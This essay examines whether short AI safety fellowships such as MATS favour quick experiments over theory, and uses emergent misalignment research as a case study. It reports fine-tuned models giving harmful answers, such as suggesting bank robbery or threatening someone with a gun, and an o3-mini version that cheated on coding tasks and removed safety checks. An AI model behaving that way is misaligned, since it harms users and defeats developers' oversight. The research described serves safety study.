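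Once MATS has chosen its mentors, they decide much of what fellows work on. One autumn 2026 stream builds monitors to catch scheming (an AI system pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Everyone in it works on the same project, and the mentor advises against side projects. A biosecurity mentor, by contrast, lets fellows choose almost any topic in the area that he agrees is useful and feasible.

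Fellows' own preferences also matter. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that of the 108 people who accepted a place for summer 2026, 40 joined their first choice and 66 joined one of their top three. MATS therefore isn't placing large numbers of philosophers in machine learning against their wishes, but we can't tell from these figures what fellows would have chosen from a different list.

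Admissions may tilt the mix further towards experiments. For the Empirical track in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants with a formula in which machine learning and software engineering together made up 28 per cent and mathematics 7 per cent. That suits a track built around experiments, but it puts a mathematician who can't yet code well at a disadvantage in the track with the most places. The Theory track requires more preparation, because MATS wants serious mathematical maturity, while the Empirical track gives comparatively little weight to education or seniority and has taken undergraduates.

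An analysis by MATS (2026) also found that, across three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. Coding skill may still matter, because mentors rated only the fellows who got in, which hides part of any real relationship. Still, the analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. If the test kept out people who would have done well, some of them may have been theorists, and a longer program with the same test would have kept them out too.

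Computing budgets can favour experiments even after fellows are admitted. MATS says Winter 2027 fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, twice the limit for non-technical tracks. A fellow looking for the right definition of trust probably can't use the whole sum as one who trains models can.

### Alice and Bob

Selection can continue after a fellowship, when people decide whether to stay in the field and funders decide whom to keep paying. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the best-known account of how this might push research towards easy problems. Wentworth tells it as a story about two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or a similar program or get a short grant.

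Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the truth. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress towards solving it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues.

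The argument has these premises:

1. Newcomers differ in how hard a problem they take on.
2. People with hard problems usually have little to show after a few months, while people with easy ones usually have something.
3. Funders, and the researchers themselves, can see whether someone has results much more easily than whether the results will matter.
4. People with results therefore stay more often than people without them.

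If all four hold, the field will gradually fill with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or lazy, and in the story Alice may be the better judge of the two.

Wentworth also believes that Bob's work doesn't help with any problem likely to decide whether AI goes well, but the argument doesn't depend on this belief. Someone who thinks debate is extremely valuable can accept all four premises and conclude that the selection happens to keep the right people. Wentworth says that under his model the easy things may be the right ones to work on.

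The premises are plausible, but Wentworth gives no data on how many fellows start on hard problems or how many of them leave. The third premise seems the most likely to be true, because funders can count papers but not averted disasters. The fourth is less certain, since a good funder might notice that Alice has learned something difficult and hire her for that reason.

How much a program's length matters depends on why Alice has no results. In the timing model, she might just have needed another six months. In Wentworth's story, she is making no progress and is right to leave, so another six months would only have delayed her leaving. A funder who sees no results in week 12 can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

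Employers can select in a similar way. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build general AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults one thinker who believes that safety is incompatible with racing, and another whose views can, with some effort, be read as permitting it. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views. If it then hires people to carry out that strategy, it will create jobs for some kinds of safety research and none for others, regardless of how long fellowships last.

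Fellowships and employers are closely linked. In the summer 2026 coalition that included researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, fellows often got money and continued mentoring to finish their projects, and often went on to work at those organisations, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Because these fellows may end up working with their mentor's colleagues, they have a reason to choose projects that interest those colleagues, apart from what they can finish by week 12.

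### Carol

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers drift towards easier problems. His third character, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice. She realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures and stop anyone from fixing them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

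Carol comes up with reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because people around her treat her work as useful.

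She turns away from the hard problems within seconds, so giving her a year wouldn't help much. Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see how to start on those problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist. He met people like this at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, though he doesn't think only theorists qualify. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He would also keep the new recruits mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to keep working on the hard problems.

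This account is difficult to test by talking to Carol. A researcher who has flinched and one who has thought carefully and is right might both say that the easier problem is a useful step. Wentworth expects people who lose one justification to find another, so almost any defence they offer can count as more evidence of flinching. He admits that he is speculating about other people's minds and being unkind to them, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments that the easy problems don't matter.

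When the forum LessWrong later reviewed posts from 2024, three reviewers discussed Wentworth's argument. One gave his post minus four points, saying that he got several verifiable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work on tractable problems. The reviewer agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy, but thought that most of the post reflected a preference for physics-style research.

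Another reviewer dismissed the account of flinching as "armchair psychologizing" and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting. The third gave the post +4 and praised the passages on flinching and recruitment, but doubted that everyone has to confront the central problem directly, because they thought people with good research taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity.

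The admissions figures support the first reviewer's view of the fellows' background. MATS made 126 offers for 2,203 applications in summer 2026, a rate of less than 6 per cent, so even if the average applicant were a typical science undergraduate, the average fellow wouldn't be. However, those figures are from after the post, and a low acceptance rate doesn't show that MATS selects for the skills Wentworth has in mind.

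Defending the choice of tractable problems works better as a reply to his tone than to his argument. A hard problem worth ten times as much as an easy one is still the wrong choice if success is a hundred times less likely. But someone who has flinched from the hard problem will also say that success is that unlikely, and may sincerely believe it. To tell whether someone has flinched or judged correctly, one needs independent evidence of how tractable the problem is, such as how people with a stronger background fare with it.

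### Ten thousand to ten

Joe Collman, who says he thinks MATS is great, criticised its stated aim of meeting existing safety teams' needs for talent. He argued that this is the right goal only if the field is already heading in roughly the right direction, and he saw little reason to believe that it is.

The field's sense of direction can be no better than its understanding, which he considers poor. Companies exert strong commercial pressure, and nobody can say clearly what counts as progress. Areas with quick empirical feedback also tend to attract researchers, which is a large part of why those areas are already crowded.

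His example is a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Most of the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and almost all the researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. He asks whether MATS should therefore train almost only interpretability researchers. If MATS allocated its 120 places in proportion to the number of researchers in each area, agent foundations would get about one fellow every eight cohorts.

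The example is extreme, but it shows why counting vacancies can't settle which research is worth doing. A field with those proportions would have the same vacancies whether it had abandoned agent foundations for good reasons or neglected it by accident.

However, allocating places in proportion only preserves a lopsided field, and something else has to favour the majority for it to become more lopsided. Collman suggests a loop in which quick, legible work makes an area look productive, which attracts more money and people. Wentworth's story suggests another mechanism, and an example with invented numbers shows how the two could combine.

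Suppose half of 100 newcomers choose easy problems and half choose hard ones, and 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second stay in the field. That leaves 30 people who chose easy problems and 10 who chose hard ones, so easy problems account for 75 per cent of those who stay. If the next 100 newcomers choose in the same proportions as those who stayed, and leave the field at the same rates as before, that share rises to 90 per cent, and to 96 per cent in the round after that.

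Suppose that funders wait a year before judging anyone, and that this raises the share of people with hard problems who stay to 40 per cent. People doing quick experiments then make up 60, 69 and 77 per cent of the group after the three rounds. The extra time slows the drift a great deal but doesn't stop it. It would stop only if both groups stayed at equal rates or a program deliberately recruited against the trend.

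Collman wanted MATS to consider the second option. He rejected the idea that MATS's choices revealed what it really valued, because an organisation's choices also depend on what its funders will pay for. He thought MATS was in a better position than most to argue for different funding, but recognised that it also had more to lose. He accepted that there is some efficiency in meeting existing demand, but thought most of these problems can't be solved unless funding changes. Kidd replied that he couldn't yet speak for MATS on its future priorities, but he had published requests for proposals as someone who helps distribute grants.

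### Telling the causes apart

Some fellowships have already changed what fellows work on by changing what they offer, without running for longer. For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) nearly doubled its number of projects to more than 80 and substantially increased the share on AI policy, while keeping projects to three months. MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations for its shorter autumn 2026 cohort. However, policy research isn't theory, and may fit into three months more easily than theory does.

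A better test would keep the mentors the same and change only the length of the fellowship. Before a cohort starts, each mentor could list the projects they would offer for twelve weeks and for a year, and a lottery could decide which fellows get the year. If mentors offered the same projects for both lengths, and both groups of fellows chose the same ones, then length would have almost no effect on project choice. If agent foundations appeared mainly on the one-year lists, that would support the critics' view that short fellowships favour quick experiments over theory.

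MATS has been running a weak version of this test by accident, because its cohorts since summer 2025 have varied between ten and twelve weeks. Some mentors take part repeatedly, so researchers could check whether the same mentor offers more theory in the longer cohorts. Two weeks is a small difference, so finding no change wouldn't mean much, but a change would suggest that mentors respond even to small differences in the deadline.

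Comparing the proposals MATS accepted with those it rejected, about half of the total in summer 2025, could show how much advisers and funders matter. If, for example, theory made up 7 per cent of the accepted projects and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, a longer fellowship with the same advisers would still turn down most theory proposals. If theory were equally rare in both groups, the shortage would arise because few applicants propose it.

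Testing Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob would mean following fellows for several years and recording what kind of problem each started with, who stayed, who left, and what funders had seen when they decided. One could test his account of Carol by asking fellows to rank problems by importance before they start and again after two weeks. If people with more mathematical training moved towards easy problems just as often as everyone else, that would count against his claim that stronger recruits would resist doing so.

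Even a very good study of mentors could understate how much a fellowship's length affects the choice of research. MATS expects many fellows in the Theory track to keep refining their results after the program. A theorist who knows this may decide that mentoring someone for twelve weeks isn't worth the trouble. Program records would show a shortage of theory mentors but not the reason for it, so researchers would have to ask the theorists who stayed away whether a longer fellowship would have changed their minds.

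## Whether quick findings on small open models hold up

Short fellowships could crowd out theory even if their experiments were all excellent. But the experiments may also be unreliable, because fellows run them in a hurry, often on models much smaller than the ones AI companies sell.

### Why fellows use small open models

MATS expects fellows in its Empirical track to run models at moderate scale and iterate quickly. Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, asks what stands between us and where we want to be when general AI arrives, then picks the problems that people can study on today's models. Another mentor on MATS's list tells applicants that working fast is very important, and that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast.

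Small models make that speed practical. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 671 billion parameters needs about 1,340 gigabytes, or at least 17 such chips, just to load. With the small model, a fellow who finds a mistake in the training data can often fix it and train again the same day.

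With open weights, researchers can also read and alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and save copies of the model throughout training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of open models every five training steps to see when bad behaviour began. OpenAI's training service doesn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, a closed model, so for that model they could only lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and look at the end result.

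### Four tests of a finding

A result from a small model is useful to AI safety only if it says something about other models too. It's worth checking whether the finding:

- replicates when other researchers repeat the experiment
- appears in larger models
- appears in models trained in the ordinary way, and not only in models that researchers deliberately trained to go wrong
- bears on the safety question that motivated the experiment.

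A quirk of one small model may replicate every time it is tested but not appear in any other model. An effect may also appear in all models and have little to do with safety.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warnings. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

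The original experiment had two useful controls. Models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not either, at least on the tests that Betley and colleagues used. This suggested that the flaws themselves mattered less than what giving them to an unsuspecting user implied.

In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that would still produce emergent misalignment. Besides code, they used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice on extreme sports, and they tried open models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers stayed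 coherent. Turner and Soligo's group also produced the effect with a tiny adapter, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter could change one of the model's weight matrices in only a single direction, which made the change much easier to study.

The follow-up appeared about four months after the original, so it took no longer than an Anthropic fellowship unless its authors learned of the original result early. Nanda is a co-author and the project fits his approach at MATS, so it is a fair example of fellowship-style research, although the two lead authors may have had him as a mentor without doing the work as fellows.

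### Replication

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o in the same month. They trained it on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained matching models on correct answers. The models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, and the others did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

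Results on open models were more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, then repeated the training with a different random seed to vary its chance elements. The models then completed 240 sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while one trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

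Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds, and another three did with one. But when they trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Someone who tried only insecure code on a small model would probably have missed emergent misalignment, so Turner and Soligo's choice of data mattered a great deal.

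Part of the medical result may not be generalisation, because advice that endangers patients is close in subject to test sentences about harm and safety. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by removing test questions that shared a subject with the training data. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on harmless answers to the same prompts.

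The controls barely changed, while most of the models trained on bad data got worse, by very different amounts. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Qwen's low score may have a technical cause, because the adapters did not modify parts of 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may also be due to chance.

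The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Most studies also use another language model to judge the answers. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

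Gupta and colleagues also trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological answers. A rate of 5 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without a control. The 40 per cent from the follow-up is much harder to dismiss. As a rough check, the strictest scoring in the comparison gave a rate 3.5 times as high as the most lenient, and dividing 40 by 3.5 gives about 11 per cent, around twice the rate from harmless data.

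The effect has replicated more consistently than the explanations for it. Turner and Soligo's group reported that the model's adapter abruptly changed direction during training as misalignment set in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup with the open model Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. They again got misaligned answers, but the changes inside the model didn't consistently coincide with those answers.

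Rao and colleagues nearly published a false result. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it from further bad training. Then they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A fellow in week eleven could easily have missed the difference in length. Rao and colleagues studied only one model, so their failure to find the transition doesn't rule it out in others.

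Another explanation has held up better. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret, and found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues then found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates back almost to normal. So a mechanism that a company found in its own closed model also seems to exist in open-weight models.

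### Larger models

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in a large model, which raises the question of whether small models are a fair substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grows with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. However, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship.

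The two results conflict less than they seem to. The correlation for insecure code comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion. Below that size, differences between model families and training methods could easily hide a modest effect of size.

A positive result on a small model therefore tells a fellow more about larger models than a negative one does. If training on bad advice makes a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned, a larger model will probably react similarly, but finding that insecure code has no effect on the small model is almost no evidence that a large one is safe.

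### Ordinary training

AI companies usually train models on data in which good examples far outnumber bad ones, not on 6,000 insecure programs alone. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was incorrect. They also trained GPT-4o on real human answers, some of them flawed, and found misalignment below 1 per cent after excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent.

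They also looked at reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks in test scenarios. Ordinary training can therefore spread bad behaviour, though here the behaviour was narrower than the bank robberies and Ponzi schemes.

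However, low scores can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model the usual questions with and without an instruction to format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
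| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good data had mostly confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the bad data. The same happened when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment when the prompt contained coding cues.

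This also changes the interpretation of one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as educational does become misaligned when the test questions mention an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues had missed this, and Betley helped correct it.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about ordinary training. Seven of their training runs on insecure code produced misalignment, and stopping earlier would have avoided it in five of them while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. But for medical advice, stopping early never avoided broad misalignment without losing more than 10 per cent of that learning. Under adversarial prompts, a version of Qwen3-235B that they had stopped training early behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may also hide some of the misalignment.

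The evidence closest to real practice comes from a company. Monte MacDiarmid and others, cited by Domingues and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment through reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment in one of those models depended on context after further training on human feedback. Fellows rarely have access to a company's production training, so testing a small-model result there often requires someone inside the company.

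### The safety question

The result matters because a developer might make a model broadly harmful through a narrow mistake. Wang and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: errors in the training data, deliberate poisoning by an attacker, and scoring that is too weak to catch cheating. The experiments bear directly on all three. A developer could also use the toxic persona feature as an early warning, because in GPT-4o it became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the usual test still showed no misalignment.

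These findings are weaker evidence about other safety worries, such as many researchers' concern that a capable AI system could hide its aims until it can act on them. A model that recommends robbing a bank to anyone who asks about money is misbehaving openly. Gupta and colleagues argue that showing how a model behaves takes different evidence from showing why, and that fine-tuning may degrade a model's reasoning or its earlier safety training without giving it a new persona. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, Ministral-3-14B had the highest misalignment score and also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes.

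### Test models that are too easy to read

Turner and Soligo's models are model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Fellows use them to test methods for detecting flaws. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed why a method's success on such a model may mean less than it seems.

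Minder and colleagues took 33 of these test models, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained 20 on false facts, six on bad advice (these came from Turner and Soligo's group), six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one, through subliminal learning, to prefer cats. Minder and colleagues fed each model ordinary web text unrelated to its special training. They recorded its activations on the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), subtracted those of the same model before the special training, and averaged the differences.

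These averages contained a readable trace of the training. When the researchers translated the averages from a model trained on risky financial advice into words, they got "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the averages back into the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad topic or aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts.

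The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues think the narrowly trained models overfit, because a model can do better on data about a single subject by representing that subject all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse on their own training data, as this explanation predicts. It also made two of the three models tested better on ordinary text.

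A fellow who builds a detector and tests it on one of these models may therefore find the flaw only because the trace is so strong. The detector could fail on a commercial model whose flaw came from varied training. This problem affects findings about behaviour less, because the models give misaligned answers whether or not anyone can read their activations.

A fairly easy remedy is to mix unrelated documents into the training data. Adding one for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, although one of the three models then learned its false facts less well. Dubiński and colleagues used the same kind of mixing, and it hid emergent misalignment unless certain cues were present. A more realistic test model may therefore have both weaker traces and better-hidden behaviour, which would make its flaw harder to detect but also make it a more informative test of the detector.

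Julian Minder and colleagues did this work at MATS, with Nanda among the advisers, so a fellowship project on small open models exposed a weakness in many similar projects. It is unclear how much the short program contributed, because Minder, who led the project and ran all the experiments, also held a doctoral fellowship.

The subliminal learning result from Anthropic's program has evidently been hard to reproduce across open models. Minder and colleagues used only one subliminal learning model, the cat model, because no other open one had reliably acquired its preference. The original finding may still be correct for the models in which the fellows observed it.

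### What a few successes can show

Research on emergent misalignment shows that a few months of quick experiments on small open models can produce a sound and important result. Independent groups have reproduced the behaviour, and it also appears in large models. The finding has changed how researchers test for hidden problems. The details needed more correction than the main result, especially the rates, one control and one account of what happens inside the model.

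Successful replication doesn't answer the complaint that other questions go unstudied. More replications of emergent misalignment won't establish when one learning process should trust another, which is the question in the agent foundations stream at MATS. The experiments could be sound even if the field should care more about that question.

We also can't infer from the successes how often fellowship research holds up. MATS fellows presented 71 projects in summer 2025. If three became famous and survived every check, and nobody tested the other 68, the share of sound results could be anything from 4 to 100 per cent. Researchers mostly replicate findings that are already well known, and even those replications can take a long time to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, which used more than a million model responses, came out 15 months after the original paper.

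A funder could get a much better estimate by picking 30 fellowship papers at random and paying independent teams to repeat the main experiment in each. If 24 of the findings held up, the true rate for all fellowship papers would probably be between about 63 and 90 per cent. The teams could also run each experiment on a larger model, where they had access to one, to measure how often findings on small models fail to hold on larger ones.

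## What short projects teach

Short fellowships can be defended as training. A fellowship paper that is wrong, unimportant or unread may still have been worth writing if it made its author a better researcher.

After Rocket, Gil and colleagues published *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, a reader asked about the cohort's best research and most promising people. The MATS team replied that it expected fellows' later careers to have more impact than their summer research. When producing research conflicts with preparing fellows for those careers, some mentors put less emphasis on output and tell fellows to change direction often, so that they get better at judging what to work on.

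The defence of short projects as training is strong, even when a project produces no useful results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a twelve-week project makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive for the next ten years. That gain is worth 26 weeks of her work, more than twice the time she spent on the project.

But a summer of theory would teach her something too, so anyone making this defence also has to show that quick experiments are better practice. The main reason is that she can finish them. In a year she could complete four twelve-week projects, and after each one a mentor could tell her what she got wrong while she still remembered why she did it, whereas a year into one large project she may not know whether her first decision was a mistake.

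### One complete cycle

In a complete project, a fellow chooses a question, designs a test, interprets the result and writes it up. Some of these skills carry over to theory better than others.

Only some fellows practise choosing a question. In summer 2023, about a quarter had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest fell in between. Those who do choose learn to check what others have done and to ask what would follow from an answer, skills that are as useful in theoretical research as in experiments. They also learn to prefer questions that an experiment can settle soon, a preference that a theorist may have to unlearn.

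Designing a test teaches people to distrust a result they like. Rao and colleagues did this when they noticed that the good answers in their training data were longer than the bad ones. A theorist does something similar when she looks for a counterexample, or checks whether her result depends entirely on one convenient assumption. The habit of distrust is therefore useful in theory too, though the experimental techniques (controls, random seeds, sample sizes) mostly aren't.

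Practice with negative results carries over less well to theory. An experiment that finds no effect still produces a finding, but when a theorist's proof fails, the theorem may be false, the definition may be wrong, or she may have missed a technique that would work, and often she can't tell which. Deciding whether to keep going is a large part of her job, and someone who gets a result every week has little practice at it.

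Writing up probably carries over best, since in both cases the author has to state a claim precisely enough for others to criticise it. But none of the four steps gives much practice in defining something that has no definition yet.

Some people who run programs for theorists think theorists would benefit from experiments. Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a program that brings academics from other fields into AI safety to study the principles of intelligent behaviour. In the discussion of Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), she wrote that she had not been entirely happy with its research after two years. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas fail to lead anywhere because researchers did not have to turn them into something they could test.

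Lucas Teixeira, the program's research director, went further and favoured immediate feedback from present-day AI systems. Adam Scholl objected that he could hardly imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work that way. Teixeira answered that Carnot and Shannon surely benefited from the industrial advances of their day. That is probably true, but it is a better argument for keeping in touch with practice over a career than for producing a result every few weeks.

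### What the mentors' ratings measure

At the end of summer 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate their support for continuing each fellow's research. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, and a 5 meant the mentor was undecided. Mentors gave 18 per cent of the projects a 10 and 28 per cent a 9, and the average was 8.1.

These scores are good but hard to interpret. MATS emphasised that 94 per cent of the ratings were 7 or higher, and a reader replied that people often treat 7 and 8 as neutral on such scales. One mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving anything higher unless it was obviously justified. An 8 could therefore mean lukewarm support from one mentor and enthusiasm from another. Some mentors also did not respond.

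Even if mentors were consistent, the ratings would not measure how much fellows learned. Mentors gave them once, at the end, so a fellow who arrived excellent and learned nothing could score as high as one who improved a lot. The question was also about whether the research should continue, and a mentor may want that because the idea is good, particularly if it was the mentor's own. All the fellows had the same eight-week research phase, so the ratings can't show whether a longer one would have taught them more.

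MATS's own account of its success weakens the case for short fellowships as training. In 2024 it wrote that the skills needed to contribute usually take years to develop, and it therefore credited much of its success to choosing the right people. It thought admitting people who were 90 per cent of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. If so, high ratings at the end of a summer may mostly reflect good admissions. The training may still matter, though, if people can't learn the last 10 per cent alone.

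On ten-point scales, fellows rated their gain in technical skill at 7.2 compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. They rated their improvement at steering their own research at 6.9, and at explaining how it would help make AI safe at 5.9. Grades on their mid-program research plans followed a similar pattern. Fellows lost the most marks on the sections about which danger the research addressed and how it would help, and did better on the plan of work.

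This suggests that in eight weeks fellows learned somewhat more about how to do research than about how to decide whether it was worth doing. The evidence is weak, because the three scales had different reference points and some fellows neglected the research plan, for instance because they already had funding. But it points to the gap the critics would expect.

The closest thing to a comparison group also comes from 2023, when 69 people began a month of remote training and 60 went on to the research phase. Most of the other nine had applied to two mentors who narrowed their applicants further, based mainly on a research sprint. Nine people are too few for a useful comparison with the fellows' later careers, and they had already done worse in the sprint.

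MATS alumni give the program mixed credit for making them more skilled. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked how the program had helped them. Better research or technical skills received the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). But the last three, which mostly help people get noticed, received 75 mentions in total. A fellowship can help someone start a career in AI safety without making them much better at research.

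### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

If short projects mainly teach people to carry out research, they may still teach what the field most needs. To find out what that was, MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews lasted from 30 minutes to two hours and were anonymous. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by Carson Jones, Ryan Kidd and two colleagues, divides people into three types:

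- **Connectors** link theory to experiment. Most can run experiments, but they choose them on the basis of their own theoretical picture of the problem. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are two of the examples.
- **Iterators** are strong experimenters who get feedback quickly and work through many experiments. Ethan Perez is the main example, and Neel Nanda is another.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

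| Employer or area of work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | iterators | amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | iterators | machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | amplifiers | iterators |
| Independent research | iterators | connectors |

The companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organisations already had a connector in their founder and needed help with the founder's ideas. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. One of the report's authors said many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors (2 or 3 per cent of the total).

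On these figures, a short fellowship full of experiments trains people for existing jobs. But one commenter compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector's most valuable work may be starting a new organisation, and the talent report's coverage of founders is deliberately brief. The report also has little on pure theorists, who are not connectors under its definition, except that there were few opportunities for them.

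Kidd accepts that MATS is not a good place to train connectors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that they often take years to develop and are in little demand on the job market, although the few who succeed can have an outsized influence on the field. He thought the ideal program for them would last 12 to 24 months, whereas MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. He also gave two reasons unrelated to length: MATS chose fellows to suit established mentors rather than for their own research ideas, and its curriculum focused on scientific and engineering skills.

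Jones, Kidd and their colleagues say that iterators with enough experience often do well in connector-like roles, which partly supports defenders who might hope that iterators become connectors later. But their interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone don't fully develop the conceptual skills. People also need years of reading and regular arguments with others in the field. A fellowship is a good place to start those arguments, but twelve weeks is too short for most of them. Their report recommends that MATS treat connectors more like residents than bootcamp students and not put too much weight on their short-term output.

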